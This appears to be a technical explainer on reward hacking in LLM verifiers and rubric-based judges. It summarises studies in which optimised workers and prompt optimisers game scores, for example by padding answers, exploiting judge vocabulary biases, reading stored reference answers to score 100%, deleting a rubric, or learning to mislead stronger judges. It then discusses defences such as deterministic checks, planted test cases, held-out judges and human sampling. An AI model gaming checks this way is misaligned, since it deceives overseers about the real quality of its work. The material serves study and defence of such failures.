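Three settings differ in how hard they press on the score:

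| Setting | What changes | Verdicts that shape it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision within one task | The answer | A few | Until the task ends |
| Repeated rewriting of the worker's prompt | The worker's instructions | Dozens to hundreds | For every later task |
| Training on the score | The model itself | Often hundreds of thousands | Wherever anyone uses the model |

### Verifier errors and rubric gaps

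One of two reasons a bad answer can score well is that the verifier misapplies the rubric. For example, the bus-lane rubric might require an answer to give the scheme's cost and compare it with the budget, but the verifier awards the point when the worker gives only the cost.

Suppose the rubric lists the points an answer should contain but has no criterion against padding or false statements. The worker adds five paragraphs on the history of bus lanes, some of them wrong. A verifier that applies this rubric perfectly still gives the answer full marks. Unlike the first problem, this one can't be fixed with a better verifier, because the fault is in the rubric.

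A developer can use stronger judges to tell verifier errors from gaps in the rubric. If the judges apply the same rubric and reject points that the verifier awarded, the verifier is probably making errors. If they award the points but prefer a lower-scoring answer when they compare the answers without the rubric, the rubric probably has a gap.

### Revision within one task

Reward hacking doesn't require training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge for five rounds of edits to 23 college application essays. People graded the essays on the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after the first edit or later declined.

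The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores were rising by the end.

The experiment was small and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens today. It does suggest testing a revision loop by having the same verifier score the final answer again in a fresh session, which takes little compute. If the score drops sharply, the earlier one was probably inflated.

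### Repeated rewriting of a prompt

Some systems improve themselves by rewriting prompts. One model reads the failed cases and edits the worker's instructions, and the system keeps the edit if the score goes up. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such systems for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. The paper lists eleven types of failure in four groups: biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong reference labels and reward hacking. Examples include:

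- While tuning a judge's prompt, the optimiser deleted the whole rubric. The scoring software couldn't read the judge's output, so it filled in a default 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real marks had been, and the system kept the broken prompt.
- A data fault labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then removed the correct tax rules from the worker's instructions to match the label.
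- The optimiser found that a judge favoured certain vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the worker was no better at finding defects.
- Workers with access to files found stored reference answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without that access, the score was 68.1%.

Each of these faults would have produced a wrong number in a single evaluation, but the optimiser turned them into changes that would have affected every later task.

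A verifier can also fit its test cases too closely. Wahi tuned the code judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it exactly matched 80% of the human scores. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. Part of the drop may come from a change in labels, because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The 15 tuning directories were probably the ones engineers scored. If so, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Developers should therefore report a verifier's accuracy only on answers that were not used to tune it.

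Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric did not improve exact agreement, which fell from 25 of the 54 directories to 23. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 28. Wahi considers this the most effective change, but the evidence is a difference of five directories in a single run.

### Training on the verifier's score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and each medical training run involved about a million scored answers.

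In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results but was not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical and 76% of scientific criteria, and the stronger one agreed on 92% of each.

#### Errors in applying the rubric

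To measure verifier errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had only just begun to credit. The table shows what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Verifier in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. By the end of the medical run with that verifier, about two-thirds of the worker's apparent new progress was undeserved. A verifier's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore greatly understate its error rate on answers from a worker trained to maximise its scores.

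The verifier made three kinds of error about equally often: it gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The stronger verifier made only about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions. Splitting a compound requirement such as "gives the cost and compares it with the budget" into two criteria might therefore help even with a good verifier.

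#### Loss of quality under a correctly applied rubric

Judges then compared the trained model with the original on a 7-point scale, without seeing the rubrics. With the weak verifier, training lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the stronger verifier, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. The stronger verifier more than halved the loss in both fields, but the trained model was still worse than the original.

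Much of the remaining loss seems to come from gaps in the rubrics. After medical training with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings were:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
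| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |

Completeness is similar to coverage, factual correctness to freedom from hallucination, and relevance to usefulness. A team that measured only coverage would have concluded that the training had worked.

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers became almost three times as long. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims.

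The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because no run changed the balance of the rubrics. No people compared the answers. The judges without rubrics were models instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, which may have exaggerated the decline. Each setup had only one training run.

### Judges without a reference answer

A verifier often has no correct answer to compare with, and may then reward whatever looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on its preferences. Zhou checked the answers against a hidden answer key. The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

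Accuracy was so low because Zhou required a format that left the worker little room to reason. When models could reason, 76% to 88% of their answers were correct before training, and the gap between accepted and correct answers after training was only 9 to 13 points. This gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the risk is greatest on tasks the worker usually fails.

Other judges accepted many of the same errors. After training, a model more than three times as large accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of three models from different families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%.

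On a sample of 128 problems, a judge told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain still had a false-accept rate of 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the worker's. The judge could see the worker's answer both times, so the improvement came from making it commit to its own answer first. Zhou also trained the worker against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the worker's answer, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

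The remedy works only if the judge can do the task. In this experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems. In a coding test, answering first helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

#### Where the remedy fits the five criteria

The remedy also needs an answer that the judge can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work. Applied to the bus-lane case, it would suit some criteria much better than others:

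| Criterion | Can the verifier answer first? | Bus-lane example |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Yes, for claims with a definite value | Calculate the change in journey times from source A, then compare it with the 15% in claim 1 |
| Hallucination | Yes, for specific details | Look for passenger numbers, find none, then read the 8% in claim 4 |
| Coverage | Partly | List the cost, the overrun and the shops before reading the answer, then judge whether each is there |
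| Specificity | There is little to gain | Whether a claim contains a figure is visible in the text |
| Usefulness | No | No single correct answer exists to match |

Even for groundedness, the remedy covers only part of the verifier's task. For claim 2, "Buses across the city got much faster", the verifier could first write down that route 12 became six minutes faster in the morning, but it would still have to judge whether six minutes counts as "much".

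### When an imperfect verifier still helps

An imperfect verifier can still improve a worker. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs while reversing the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With accurate results, the trained model scored 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups changed the average score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. The estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

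They also replaced the tests with models that predicted whether each program would pass:

| Source of the score | Best result |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| Small model as verifier (4 billion parameters) | 0.704 |
| Larger model as verifier (30 billion parameters) | 0.871 |
| Real tests | 0.900 |

Even the small verifier produced a large improvement, though each model verifier had only one run.

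Random verifier errors are less dangerous than consistent ones because the worker can't learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the worker can trigger may halt its progress or make its performance collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

The worker has to discover an error in the verifier before it can exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge in eight training setups. The worker began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of them, and never did in the other two. Exploitation began sooner when the feature the judge favoured already tended to appear in good answers.

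Stopping training early can preserve real gains. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

The training score alone doesn't show when to stop training, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's own likelihoods. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. In all four runs, the two likelihoods were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

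A product that revises each answer two or three times optimises against the score far less than any of these training runs. The essay experiment shows that some risk remains, but limiting the number of rounds and using a fresh session for each verdict may be enough protection when errors do little damage.

### Defences and their limits

Stronger optimisation pressure calls for more protection, and no single defence addresses both verifier errors and rubric gaps. Gupta and Joshi also found that researchers had tested most defences against only one kind of error.

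#### Deterministic checks

Good writing can't persuade a fixed program. In Wahi's system, programmed checks can overrule the model that reviews proposed changes to a prompt, but not the other way round. Over about fifty rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The model had approved six of them, and those six lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

A program could check that every figure in the bus-lane worker's answer appears in a source or follows from a recorded calculation. It would catch the invented 8% but not "much faster". Agent-as-a-Verifier writes new checks for each task, so it can catch more kinds of error, as it did with the faulty matrix program.

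Wahi also plants test cases with reference answers that no legitimate analysis could produce. A worker that passes one has probably seen the stored answer. These cases can reveal a leak, but they don't detect a worker that has only learned which phrases the judge scores highly.

#### Criteria for unwanted content

Fixing a gap in the rubric requires changing the rubric. Criteria against unsupported claims, repetition and irrelevant material would reduce the reward for padding, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing them. But it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. If these criteria carry too much weight, the worker may give evasive answers.

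*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Yang and colleagues instead keep the rubric but randomly leave out some of its criteria at each training step, so that the worker can't rely on any one of them. For the largest model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But this only slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method.

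#### Held-out judges

A held-out judge scores the worker's answers but does not influence how the worker changes. It can be a more expensive model than the verifier because it runs less often. Yang and colleagues ran one every 20 steps, and it cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

This defence is limited because judges miss some of the same errors. When Zhou trained a worker against three judges at once, a fourth, held-out judge went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a relatively weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, could learn to mislead much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A rising score from a held-out judge is therefore only weak evidence of improvement, though a falling score is still a useful warning.

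#### Fresh human samples

A developer eventually needs information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training in which the verifier's verdicts are the only feedback. Suppose a verifier accepts claims 1 and 4 of the bus-lane answer, though claim 4 is false. The training record of claims and verdicts would be the same if claim 4 were true. No analysis of that record alone, however detailed the record is, can guarantee finding the false claim. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

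Checking a sample of accepted answers supplies the missing information. Corrections based on such checks reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in experiments by Moya and colleagues. Their theory assumes that the checks are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes.

The samples have to be new, because the worker's errors change as it adapts, and they have to be large enough. In Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other sets with held-out cases had only four to eight of them, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. To look for reward hacking, a developer should draw most of the sample from accepted answers, because that is where undetected errors remain.
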